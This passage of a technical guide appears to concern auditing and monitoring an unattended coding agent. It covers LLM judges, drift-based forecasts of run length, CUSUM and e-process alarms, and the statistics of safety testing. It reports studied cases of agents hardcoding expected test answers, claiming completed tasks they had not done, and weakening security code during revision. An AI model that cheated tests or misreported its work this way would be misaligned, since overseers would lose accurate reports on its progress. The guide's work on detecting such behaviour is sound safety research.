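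The simulator's formula is another limitation, because the judge would have looked better if the formula had rewarded customer praise. Park and Choi defend their choice with evidence from online experiments, where by some reports about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible did not help. We should not expect the gap to be the same size on other tasks, but its direction is more likely to hold, because reading a web page does not tell anyone how visitors will respond to it.

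### What an acceptance is worth

Even if the judge's two rates were exact, they would not determine how often its acceptances are wrong. That also depends on how many of the proposed changes help. Let h be the share of changes that help, c the share of those that the judge accepts, and a the share of unhelpful changes that it accepts. Then

share of acceptances that are wrong = a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + ch)

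In the experiment, 44% of the changes helped, and the judge had a = 0.40 and c = 0.63. Out of 100 such changes, the judge would accept about 28 of the 44 helpful ones and 22 of the other 56, so about 45% of its acceptances would be wrong.

| Changes that help, out of 100 | Helpful changes accepted | Unhelpful changes accepted | Acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 28 | 22 | 45% |
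| 25 | 16 | 30 | 66% |
| 10 | 6 | 36 | 85% |

A long run tends to move down this table. In the experiment, the first cycle of every run brought an improvement, because the original pages had obvious faults. Once the agent has fixed those, fewer of its ideas help, and the same judge becomes less trustworthy. The calculation assumes that a and c stay the same, but they may well get worse, since late changes are often subtle.

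A judge must therefore meet a strict standard to be useful late in a run. Acceptance raises the odds that a change helped by a factor of c/a, about 1.6 for this judge. If 10% of changes help and the engineer wants at most 20% of acceptances to be wrong, acceptance has to raise those odds from 1:9 to 4:1, so c/a must be at least 36. A judge that accepted 90% of improvements could then accept at most 2.5% of other changes.

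### Judges on other tasks

Judges have done well at detecting cheating in code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents hard programming problems and made it easy to cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program. On problems with clear specifications, a GPT-5 judge that read the problem and the final code caught all 12 known cases of cheating and raised one false alarm. That is a small sample, however, and the researchers did not review every submission that no detector had flagged.

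This judge had access to the evidence it needed, because a program that contains the expected answers can be recognised by reading it. But it measured honesty rather than progress. Depending on the agent, 21% to 37% of submissions on these problems were honest attempts that gave wrong answers, and a perfect cheating detector would pass all of them.

Detecting cheating also gets harder in larger projects. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their judge raised false alarms on 1% of honest submissions when problems with unclear specifications were included, while METR's false alarm rate on more complex tasks was 4.6%. Both groups missed about 17% of the cheating.

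Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that judges did poorly on false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows that it has not. For example, an agent might tell an airline customer that a refund is on its way when the database has no record of one. In simulated airline and retail customer service, false successes made up 45 to 48% of failures. On a set of personal-app tasks, agents reported success in 76% of the failures where they gave an explicit status. That figure excludes two kinds of agent that always reported success when they finished.

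Advani tested five judge models with several prompts on the customer-service runs and measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. Confident language seems to have misled the judges, which rated runs with words like "successfully" as more complete whether or not the agent had done the work. The best result came from hiding the agent's closing message.

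These judges could see the agent's tool outputs, and giving them the full task specification did not help. This complicates Park and Choi's explanation, because the judges failed even with much of the relevant evidence. That evidence may have been harder to use, since checking a refund can mean following many messages and database calls, which is harder than counting the steps on a signup page. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also older than the best current models, so newer ones might do better.

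The personal-app results are weaker evidence of how well judges work. For those results, Advani compared false successes with failures the agent had admitted. Neither kind of run had completed its task, so a judge that correctly marked both as incomplete would score about 0.5. Either a good judge or a bad one could therefore have produced the best reported score of 0.54.

Advani also trained a simple classifier on the words in the customer-service runs. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks not used in its training. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, whereas the best judge found 13%.

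The second comparison exaggerates the classifier's advantage. The reported figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. Even if every flag had been correct, flagging 10% of the judge's runs would have caught only 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on these proportions, so the AUROC scores, 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge, are a better comparison. Half of the classifier's flags at the 10% setting were false alarms, so it is useful for choosing which runs a person should check, but not for deciding alone.

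### Loss of calibration

A meter that works today may later lose calibration, meaning that its readings no longer relate to the real goal in the same way. The AUROC of Advani's classifier fell to 0.69 when Advani moved it between airline and retail conversations, and to between 0.68 and 0.73 when Advani trained it on models from 2024 and tested it on models from 2026.

A meter can stop tracking the real goal for two main reasons. The meter itself can change, for instance when a provider updates the model behind an LLM judge. The work can also change, because of a new agent, a new task or a later stage of the same run. The engineer can detect a changed meter by saving some old cases and rescoring them later, since different scores on identical work must come from the meter. This test can't detect a change in the work because the saved cases stay the same, so the engineer also needs new cases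 with new outside measurements.

Repairing a meter may not take much data. Advani's classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new type of conversation.

### Auditing a meter

An audit compares the meter's readings with an outside measurement of the same work. For the overnight agent, the outside measurement could be a set of tests that another engineer wrote and stored where the agent cannot access them.

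Hidden tests are also imperfect. Gabor and colleagues found three solutions that passed both the visible and the hidden tests by exploiting gaps in them, without solving the general problem. In other cases, a legitimate solution failed a hidden test because it was too slow or didn't handle an unusual input.

Some outside measurements are also too noisy to judge single changes. Suppose a website gets about 100 signups a day, with a random variation of about 10. Clearly detecting an improvement of 5 signups a day would take about a month of data before the change and another month after it. A loop that makes a change every hour needs a faster meter, with the slow measurement as a check.

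The audit can proceed as follows.

1. Before looking at any results, write down what counts as an improvement. Decide in particular how to treat changes that have no effect, since Park and Choi's results depended on this.

2. Choose cycles at random from early and late in the run, including rejected changes. The harness has to save those changes before undoing them, because without them nobody can tell how many improvements the meter rejected.

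3. Take the outside measurement for each chosen cycle. Anyone who grades the work by hand should not see the meter's reading first. The results should also stay hidden from the agent, or it may start working towards the audit instead of the goal.

4. Calculate both error rates: the share of unhelpful changes that the meter accepted and the share of improvements that it rejected. With 100 cases of a kind, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points, and with 25 cases it is about 20. Finding no errors in 30 cases still leaves room for a true rate of about 10%.

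5. Put the rates into the formula for wrong acceptances, using the share of changes that help at the current stage of the run. An average over the whole run would make late acceptances look more reliable than they are.

6. If the meter gives a number instead of a verdict, compare its changes with real changes within the same run. A meter that only recognises easy repositories will give higher readings to runs that succeed, even if its reading never responds to the agent's work. For a meter that claims to give a probability, also check that about 80% of the runs with a reading of 0.8 succeed.

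7. Repeat the audit at regular intervals, and after any change to the agent's model, the judge's model or prompt, or the type of task.

Repeat audits can be smaller than the first. Suppose the first audit found that the meter accepted 10% of unhelpful changes, and each later audit checks 20 new unhelpful changes. The engineer could do a full audit whenever the meter accepts five or more of the 20. If the rate is still 10%, a small audit will trigger an unnecessary full audit about 4% of the time. If the rate has risen to 30%, a small audit will detect the increase about 76% of the time.

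## Turning meter readings into a forecast

Suppose the engineer trusts the count of failing tests after the audit. Over 20 cycles the count has fallen from 40 to 30, an average of half a test per cycle. The obvious forecast divides the 30 remaining failures by this rate, which gives another 60 cycles. Drift analysis, a branch of probability theory, shows when this division is correct for a random process. The drift is the expected fall in the meter reading over the next cycle, given everything that has happened so far.

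### The additive drift theorem

Let V be the meter, V₀ its starting value, and T the number of cycles until it first reaches zero. The additive drift theorem has two conditions, for some fixed d greater than zero:

- V never goes below zero.
- In every unfinished state, whatever the history, the expected fall of V in the next cycle is at least d.

If both hold, then the expected finishing time, averaged over all possible runs, satisfies

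E[T] ≤ V₀ / d

If 40 tests are failing and the count is expected to fall by at least d = 0.5 each cycle, the agent needs at most 80 cycles on average. This holds even if the count rises in some cycles and what happens in one cycle depends on earlier ones. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (Kötzing, 2024) gives the example of a lottery winner with a million dollars, whose balance falls by an expected 10,000 dollars a day. The money lasts 100 days on average, even if the winner gambles and bets more after a good day.

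The theorem fails for meters that can go below zero. For example, a meter might stay at 1 with probability 99% at each step and otherwise jump to −99. Its expected fall is 1 per step, so the formula gives one step, but the jump takes 100 steps on average. A count of failing tests avoids this problem because it can't go below zero.

Kötzing and Krejca (2018), in *First-Hitting Times Under Additive Drift*, prove the theorem by adding the promised progress back to the meter:

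Yₜ = Vₜ + d·t

In each cycle V falls by at least d on average and d·t rises by exactly d, so Y does not rise on average, which makes it a supermartingale. The optional stopping theorem then implies that the expected value of Y at the finish is at most its starting value, V₀. At the finish V is zero, so Y equals d·T. Therefore d·E[T] ≤ V₀, which gives the bound E[T] ≤ V₀/d. Most of the work in the full proof is showing that E[T] is finite, which the theorem requires.

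Lengler (2017) notes in *Drift Analysis* that mathematicians have proved this theorem many times under different names. In stability theory, it is part of the Lyapunov function method.

### How late a run can be

If runs average 80 cycles, Markov's inequality gives a first bound on the probability of a very long run. A non-negative quantity reaches at least k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so a run lasts 800 cycles or more with probability at most 10%.

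The bound becomes much smaller if no cycle changes the count by more than 3. A run that is still unfinished at cycle 800 has a Y of at least 0.5 × 800 = 400. Since Y started at 40 and does not rise on average, it must have climbed by 360 through bad luck. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits the chance of this. Each change in Y lies between −2.5 and 3.5, a range of width w = 6, and

P(T > t) ≤ exp(−2r² / (t·w²)), where r = d·t − V₀

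For t = 800 the exponent is −9, so the chance is at most about 0.0001.

| Deadline in cycles | Markov's bound on missing it | Azuma–Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 50% | 57% |
| 240 | 33% | 23% |
| 500 | 16% | 0.7% |
| 800 | 10% | 0.01% |

Other versions of the inequality are looser. Kötzing and Krejca's version uses only the largest possible change in Y, 3.5, and gives 0.13% at 800 cycles. A ready-made formula in Kötzing's survey gives 6%. These figures do not conflict, because each is an upper limit.

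A coding agent won't keep to a limit of three newly broken tests per cycle on its own. The harness can enforce the limit by undoing edits that break more than three tests, but this also changes the drift. Large falls in the number of failing tests matter too, because a drift of 0.5 could come from rare repairs that each fix 30 tests, with an average of 60 idle cycles between them. The finishing time would then depend mostly on luck.

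### Ranking supermartingales

If someone proves the drift condition for every reachable state, V becomes a certificate, which researchers who verify randomised programs call a ranking supermartingale. It works like a ranking function, except that V only has to fall on average. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) traces the method to work by Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan in 2013 and by Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns in 2015.

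A ranking supermartingale proves that a program's expected finishing time is finite, which is a stronger result than halting with probability 1. For example, suppose a program starts with a positive whole number and adds or subtracts one with equal probability until it reaches zero. It will halt with probability 1, but its expected finishing time is infinite, so it has no ranking supermartingale. *New Approaches for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) develops other methods for such programs.

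Software usually searches for these certificates among formulas of a fixed shape, so it can miss one that exists. *Deciding Termination of Simple Randomized Loops* (Meyer and Giesl, 2025) gives a procedure that avoids this search for one narrow class of programs. Each program is a single loop that picks one of two linear updates at random in every pass. If the two updates are mathematically well-behaved and give the same result in either order, the procedure always determines whether the expected running time is finite for every input.

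Language models can now write drift proofs too. In *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), a model designs evolutionary algorithms, which improve a solution through random changes, and proves in Lean how long they take. These proofs are feasible because the random changes have known probabilities, so the model only has to bound the chances of a step improving or worsening the solution. Nobody knows these probabilities for the overnight agent's next edit, so the engineer has to estimate the drift from logs.

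### A trap that the average hides

An average rate of progress across logged runs does not guarantee that rate from every state. Suppose the team has 1,000 logged runs that started with 40 failing tests. In 980 of them, the count fell by half a test per cycle, and the runs finished after 80 cycles. In the other 20, the agent's first edit damaged the test configuration, and the count stayed at 40 whatever the agent did next, until the cap stopped the run at cycle 500.

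Without the cap, 2% of the runs would never finish, so the expected finishing time is infinite. Yet the average across all runs looks healthy, with 39,200 tests fixed in 88,400 cycles, or 0.44 per cycle, which gives a forecast of about 90 cycles. The Azuma–Hoeffding formula with d = 0.44 puts the chance of exceeding 800 cycles at about 0.1%, when the true chance is 2%. Kötzing makes the same point with a secret coin toss that decides whether a process will ever move.

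Kötzing proves that the theorem's bound on E[T] also holds if, at every cycle number t, the average fall among the runs still unfinished at t is at least d. In the example, this average is 0.49 up to cycle 80 and zero afterwards, because only trapped runs are left. A plot of the average against cycle number would show the drop to zero, which the pooled figure hides because successful runs contribute almost nine-tenths of the logged cycles.

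This weaker condition is enough for Markov's inequality but not for the Azuma–Hoeffding bound. Lengler explains that bounding the chance of a very late finish requires sufficient drift under every possible history.

Deleting failed runs from the logs can hide the trap completely. In the example, the measured drift would then be exactly 0.5 at every cycle. A small set of logs may also contain no trapped run. If each run has a 2% chance of being trapped, 50 runs will include no trapped run 36% of the time, and it takes about 150 runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

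### Slowing near the goal

Agents tend to fix the easy tests early. Suppose the drift is proportional to the number of failing tests, so that it is 0.5 with 40 tests left and 0.0125 with one left. The multiplicative drift theorem covers this case. If the drift is at least δV, and V takes whole-number values, then

E[T] ≤ (1 + ln V₀) / δ

With δ = 0.0125, the bound is 375 cycles, compared with the 80 that the first few cycles would suggest. The additive theorem is valid here only with d = 0.0125, the smallest drift anywhere, which gives a bound of 3,200 cycles. According to *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (2019), a very small worst-case drift can make the additive bound far too high.

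The engineer does not need to assume a particular pattern. If h(v) is the smallest drift when v tests are failing, and h does not increase as the goal gets closer, Kötzing's variable drift theorem gives

E[T] ≤ 1/h(1) + 1/h(2) + … + 1/h(V₀)

The following invented figures show how this works.

| Failing tests left | Drift | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to 40 | 0.8 | 20 / 0.8 = 25 cycles |
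| 11 to 20 | 0.5 | 10 / 0.5 = 20 cycles |
| 4 to 10 | 0.2 | 7 / 0.2 = 35 cycles |
| 1 to 3 | 0.05 | 3 / 0.05 = 60 cycles |

The bound totals 140 cycles, including 60 for the last three tests. When half of the tests pass, a straight-line forecast predicts that the rest will pass within 25 cycles, but the bound for the remaining work is 115. If the measured drift is higher at one level than at another level farther from the goal, the engineer should use the lower value for both. If any level has zero drift, this method gives no bound.

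In the last stretch, the drift may even point away from the goal, with each repair breaking more than it fixes. Kötzing's survey includes theorems for this case, where the time to cross the stretch can grow exponentially with its width.

### Useful work that raises the count

Some good repairs raise the number of failing tests before lowering it. Suppose the agent replaces an old date library and the count goes from 24 to 30, 29, 26, 20 and 14. The count falls by ten over five cycles but rises by six in the first. If the agent's next cycle usually raises the count from such a state, the drift condition fails there.

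The engineer can instead test the drift over blocks of k cycles and require an expected fall of at least k·d per block. The bound V₀/d still holds if a run that finishes partway through a block is counted as falling by d in each unused cycle. The blocks should be a little longer than the detours in successful runs. The engineer should also fix their boundaries in advance, because a block that starts at the top of a detour counts the recovery but not the rise before it.

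Grouping cycles into blocks weakens the bound on very late finishes. If each cycle can change the count by up to 3, a block of five can change it by up to 15. For 800 cycles, the Azuma–Hoeffding formula then uses 160 blocks, each with a range of 30, and its bound rises from 0.01% to 17%. Markov's bound of 10% is now tighter.

### Estimating the drift

The theorem allows cycles to depend on each other, but the margin of error on a measured drift must account for that dependence. For example, 20 runs of 50 cycles might show an average change of 0.5 per cycle, with a standard deviation of 2. If all 1,000 changes were independent, the margin would be about ±0.12. But some repositories are harder than others, and if the underlying drift varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin is about ±0.25. The true average could then be as low as 0.25, which would double the forecast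 from 80 to 160 cycles.

A reasonable procedure for the team's logs is as follows.

1. Include every run, whether it succeeded, failed or hit the cap. Choose the block length before looking at the results.

2. Group the blocks by task type and by the meter's level at the start of the block. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that a single monitor for all topics never detected a mild decline in quality confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did so with the same sampling budget.

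3. Within each group, calculate one average per run, then compare the runs with each other. This gives an honest margin of error. Use the lower end of the range for the forecast.

4. For each cycle number, calculate the average fall among the runs still unfinished, and note how many runs that average rests on.

5. Read the longest runs one by one, including all those that hit the cap. If several got stuck in the same way, that state is a trap and needs its own entry in the forecast.

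6. Try the forecast on runs that played no part in steps 2 to 5. If it gives a 16% chance of missing the cap and 30% of those runs miss it, the estimated drift is too high somewhere.

### Watching a live run with CUSUM

Past runs cannot show whether tonight's run has fallen into a trap. For that the engineer needs an alarm, and the standard choice is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let xₜ = Vₜ₋₁ − Vₜ be the fall of the meter in cycle t. Starting from S₀ = 0, the harness calculates

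Sₜ = max{0, Sₜ₋₁ + d/2 − xₜ}

and raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level. With d = 0.5 and an alarm level of 5, a cycle that leaves the count unchanged adds 0.25, so a complete stall triggers the alarm after 20 cycles. Breaking one test adds 1.25 and fixing one subtracts 0.75. The floor at zero keeps fast progress early in the night from building up credit that would hide a later stall.

CUSUM would also catch the agent that keeps fixing one of tests 8 and 23 and breaking the other, even if it writes a different edit each time, because the number of failing tests would not fall.

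In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) describe CUSUM using a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the latest reading would be after the change than before it. The method multiplies these ratios and restarts from 1 whenever the product drops below 1. If the readings are normally distributed with mean d in a healthy run and 0 in a stalled one, the logarithm of the ratio is proportional to d/2 − xₜ, which gives the formula above. When both distributions are known and the readings are independent, no method with the same frequency of false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay.

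The alarm level sets how often false alarms occur. If the changes are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, a standard approximation gives one false alarm per 140 healthy cycles at level 5. That is too many for runs that last 80 cycles. Raising the level to 8.6 gives about one per 1,000 cycles, but a complete stall then takes 35 cycles to detect.

Where the agent takes detours, S should change only once per block, with k·d/2 in place of d/2, because a single cycle that breaks six tests would otherwise push S past 5 and set off the alarm. Where the drift depends on the level, d should depend on it too, which makes the alarm slow near the goal. With a healthy drift of 0.05, each stalled cycle adds only 0.025 to S, so S takes 200 cycles to reach 5, and a stuck run looks almost the same as a slow one for a long time.

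### Why repeated significance tests mislead

If an engineer runs an ordinary statistical test after every cycle, and stops the agent when progress is significantly below normal at the 5% level, the overall chance of a false alarm rises above 5%. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) quotes an old name for this practice, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The chance is 5% if the engineer tests once, at a time chosen in advance. With 20 tests on separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Repeated tests on the same growing log share data, so the chance rises more slowly.

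Li measured the effect in software that compares an LLM judge's scores with human labels. A test at the 5% significance level, repeated on a moving window at every new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams with no change. In streams that did change, 16 of the test's 60 detections came before the change.

### Betting against a healthy run

Anytime-valid methods allow a check of the readings after every cycle. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses the term α-valid for a monitor whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. One way to build such a monitor is to bet against the claim that the run is healthy.

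Start with one unit of play money. Before each cycle choose a stake λ, and after the cycle multiply the money by

eₜ = 1 + λ(d − xₜ)

If the expected fall is at least d in every cycle, the expected value of this factor is at most 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 5%, the harness raises the alarm at 20 units. The sequence of amounts is an e-process. The changes don't have to be independent or normally distributed, but they need a known limit. If a cycle can fix at most three tests and d is 0.5, λ must be at most 0.4 to keep the money from going negative.

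With λ = 0.2, a stalled cycle multiplies the money by 1.1, so a complete stall raises it from 1 to 20 in 32 cycles. A cycle that fixes three tests halves the money. The money tends to shrink during a long healthy stretch, which delays a later alarm. If 0.3 units are left when the stall begins, the alarm takes 45 cycles.

Shin and colleagues solve this with e-detectors, which in effect start new bets as the run goes on. Like CUSUM, the simplest one restarts from one unit whenever its money falls below that. With an alarm at 1,000 units, the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 1,000 cycles, but the chance of ever raising a false alarm is no longer limited.

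| Monitor | Promise for a healthy run | Cycles to detect a complete stall |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, level 5 | About 140 cycles per false alarm, if changes are independent and normal | 20 |
| CUSUM, level 8.6 | About 1,000 cycles per false alarm, on the same assumptions | 35 |
| E-process, level 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 32, if the stall starts at once |
| E-detector, level 1,000 | At least 1,000 cycles per false alarm | 73 |

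The last monitor takes about twice as long as CUSUM at a similar false-alarm rate, because it makes no assumption about independence or the shape of the distribution. For an agent whose cycles clearly depend on each other, it may be worth waiting the extra 38 cycles. If that delay is too long, CUSUM is still useful, but the team should measure its false alarms on past healthy runs instead of relying on the formula.

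The same bets produce a confidence sequence, a series of ranges for the drift that all hold at once with, say, 95% probability. The harness bets against every possible drift m and keeps in the range the values against which it has won less than 20 units. With λ = 0.2, a complete stall rules out m = 0.5 after 32 cycles but m = 0.1 only after 152. At cycle 40, the engineer can therefore conclude that the run is slower than forecast, but not that it has stopped making progress.

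### Learning what failing runs look like

Many learned meters do not measure distance, so no drift d applies to them. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, handle such scores by comparing them with those of past runs. After each step they calculate

Mₜ = p₀(scores so far) / p₁(scores so far)

where p₀ is how probable these scores are in a run that will fail, and p₁ how probable they are in one that will succeed. If both were known exactly, M would be an e-process and an alarm at 1/α would stop at most a share α of successful runs. In practice the system estimates the ratio from labelled runs and sets the alarm level from others. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that this weakens the guarantee, which now holds only with high probability over the choice of those runs.

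Without these steps, stopping a run whenever a well-calibrated score falls below 5% could end many runs that would have succeeded. Calibration only means that 5% of runs with a score of 5% succeed. It does not determine how many successful runs fall below 5% at some point.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method with three agents on six sets of maths problems and questions. On one set, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, it flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Stopping at a raw score of 0.4 flagged 84% of failing runs and 60% of successful ones. On a set of maths problems, the method used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, so it lost correct answers almost in proportion to the tokens it saved. The alternatives needed over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

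With the paper's settings and a 5% false-alarm target, the system needs at least 116 successful runs to set the level before it can raise any alarm. The researchers recommend a few hundred runs in all.

A learned meter may set off an alarm because the judge has changed rather than because the work has stalled. Li tells these causes apart by continuously running the rescoring test described earlier on a fixed set of human-labeled items. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 trials with a silent change of judge model, and in 110 of 120 trials in which a stricter prompt had disturbed the main monitor.

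### What a forecast may claim

A defensible forecast states the measurement separately from what the theorem implies. For the overnight agent, it might read: "In 150 runs on this type of task, at every cycle up to 200, the count fell by an average of at least 0.5 per cycle among unfinished runs. If this continues, the average finishing time is at most 80 cycles, and at most 16% of runs will reach the cap of 500." The second sentence is conditional because the logs contain no data after cycle 200. The forecast omits the Azuma–Hoeffding figure of 0.7% because nobody has shown that the drift is sufficient under every history.

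The forecast should report known traps separately. If 3 of the 150 runs got stuck, an average finishing time for all 150 is meaningless unless run length is capped. The engineer can give the average for the other 147 and report that about 2% never finish. Even if no run got stuck, the engineer could have missed a trap that affects up to about 2% of runs.

Several changes void the forecast:

- a new model, prompt or tool, or a new rule for summarising the history
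- a different type of task, or a count higher than any in the logs
- new or deleted tests, which change what one unit of the meter means
- a new version of the judge, if the meter uses one
- an agent that has begun to work on the meter instead of the repository

An alarm voids the forecast for that run. If the alarm goes off at cycle 90 with seven tests failing, the engineer should compare the run with past runs that set off the same alarm, rather than treat it as a typical run with seven tests left. If 6 of 20 such runs went on to finish, the best estimate of this run's chance of finishing is 30%, with a 95% range from about 12% to 54%.

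## Keeping the process out of unsafe states

A run can finish on forecast and still do serious damage along the way. In the earlier example of the wiped database, the number of failing tests would fall just as it would after a proper fix. Later cycles can make up for lost progress, but they can't change the fact that the run entered an unsafe state.

### Better code with more vulnerabilities

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) studied how repeated revision affects code security. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, revise 24 small programs ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, which made 96 chains. They counted vulnerabilities with a static analyser, which searches code for known kinds of flaw without running it. After ten rounds, 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities than at the start.

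The share was 52.8% when the instruction was to add features and 28.6% when it was to make the code more secure. These figures are approximate, because the rates for the four instructions average 41% when they should average 43.7%.

Newer models had lower rates, from 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3 to 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano. But those rates count only critical and high-severity flaws, so they don't show how much the models have improved.

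*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) reports a similar pattern, with 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. Later rounds added flaws faster than early ones, while the code generally looked more sophisticated after each round.

One remedy is to reject any revision that fails a check. Chen, Bian and colleagues tried several checks with GPT-5-Nano. They also had a stronger model look for damage that the analyser has no rule for, such as missing input validation.

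| What a revision had to pass | Chains with more serious flaws found by the analyser | Chains with more hidden damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| The program's tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| The static analyser | 0% | 20.8% |
| Both | 0% | 12.5% |
| The researchers' full method | 0% | 2.1% |

The second row is closest to the overnight agent's situation. The percentages are consistent with 96 chains per method, so hidden damage grew in 22 chains with the test requirement and in 12 without it. Both this difference and the one for the static analyser could be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that passing tests protects security.

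In one case, the model was told to simplify the code and deleted the function that validated user input. The analyser reported nothing because the remaining database queries still had a safe form. The researchers' full method lists such protective code and rejects any revision that removes an important item. The drawback is that only 77% of the revision tasks ended with an accepted change.

### The arithmetic of rare events

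Suppose the team runs the agent 300 times in a test environment and sees no violation. If each run has a probability p of a violation and the runs are independent, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3/N rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For 300 runs, the rule gives a bound of about 1%.

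| Clean independent runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of a violation in the next 100 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test cannot show that. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 clean runs. At eight hours each, these runs would take 27 years on one machine, or 100 days on a hundred. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates such software requires.

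A test needs more episodes if a failure occurs. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 episodes without a failure, 77 with one failure and 105 with two. The calculation applies separately to each test condition. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which plans tests of AI agents that operate networks, allows a few hundred runs per condition to support a claim of less than 1% damage.

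Small safety tests also let many unsafe systems through. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robot skill passed its exam only if none of 100 episodes ended in a safety abort. A skill that aborts in 1% of episodes meets this requirement 37% of the time, and one that aborts in 3% still meets it 5% of the time. Four borderline skills, rerun on 300 more layouts, had nearly the same success rate (96 to 97%), but their abort rates ranged from almost zero to between 3 and 4%.

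Risk also accumulates within a run. If each cycle has a probability ε of a violation, a run of n cycles has a probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ of at least one violation. If ε is 1 in 10,000, that chance is almost 5% for a run of 500 cycles. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a safeguard with a 5% failure rate per cycle is more likely than not to fail within 14 cycles.

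They also show that the formula still gives a valid lower bound when cycles aren't independent, provided that the risk in each cycle is at least ε regardless of what happened in earlier cycles. That condition can fail. In their tests with planted attacks, an agent with ordinary safeguards was compromised in 2.9% of five-cycle runs. At that rate, about 11% of 20-cycle runs would be compromised, but the actual figure was 6.2% for both 10 and 20 cycles.

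### What clean test runs leave out

Three hundred runs are rarely 300 independent trials. If the team tests 30 repositories ten times each, and the repository largely determines whether the agent causes damage, the evidence is closer to 30 trials and the bound is closer to 10%. Singh (2026) warns in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that separate episodes are not automatically independent, and that counting the actions within them adds no independent trials.

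A shared cause can also hide a risk from testing. Suppose that on one night in a hundred, a faulty package release makes every run delete data. A team that does all its testing in one night will probably see nothing. If it later starts 100 runs on a single night, the chance of any violation is 1%, compared with 63% if the runs failed independently, but if a violation does occur, all 100 runs will delete data.

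Damage that takes several steps needs a different calculation. Suppose an agent can destroy the backups only after passing four obstacles in order, with a 1% chance of success on each attempt. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all four within 100 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the chance is 1.8%. An unattended loop often keeps its progress, because its files and notes survive from one cycle to the next.

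*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many deployment attempts clean test results can cover, depending on whether a failure erases the agent's progress. In its example, an agent fails all ten test attempts at each of four obstacles, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of passing all four is at most 1%. The test results support that claim for 169 deployment attempts if a failure erases progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps it.

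The calculation requires that success at one obstacle does not raise the chance of success at the next. Suppose instead that a password available in 1% of runs gets the process past two obstacles. Tests of each obstacle alone would show a 1% success rate, and the chance of passing both would also be 1%, not 0.01%.

Test conditions may also differ from real ones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume, without testing it, that success rates measured from prepared starting states are at least as high as those the agent will have in deployment. The overnight agent might be tested on a server with a small copy of the database, no colleagues committing code and no message history from three days of work.

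A team can search for failures instead of sampling at random. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) proposes training a model to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, then testing those conditions first. This can expose a rare problem much sooner, but the 3/N rule does not apply directly to the selected tests because they do not represent ordinary use.

Singh's main result is that passing an assessment cannot limit what happens afterwards if an attacker can stay inactive until the assessment ends. Something has to keep checking the system while it operates.

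### Checking each action against rules

The simplest run-time check happens before an action. The agent proposes a command, and the harness compares it with a list of rules, then runs it, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. A rule might forbid deleting more than 1,000 customer records.

To apply this rule, the harness must be able to determine what the command will do before it runs. It can count the records that a plain database query selects, but it cannot work out the effect of every script. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes the same limitation in robotics, where "shields" that block unsafe actions rely on some prior knowledge of the system. Time is less of a problem, because the command can wait until the check finishes.

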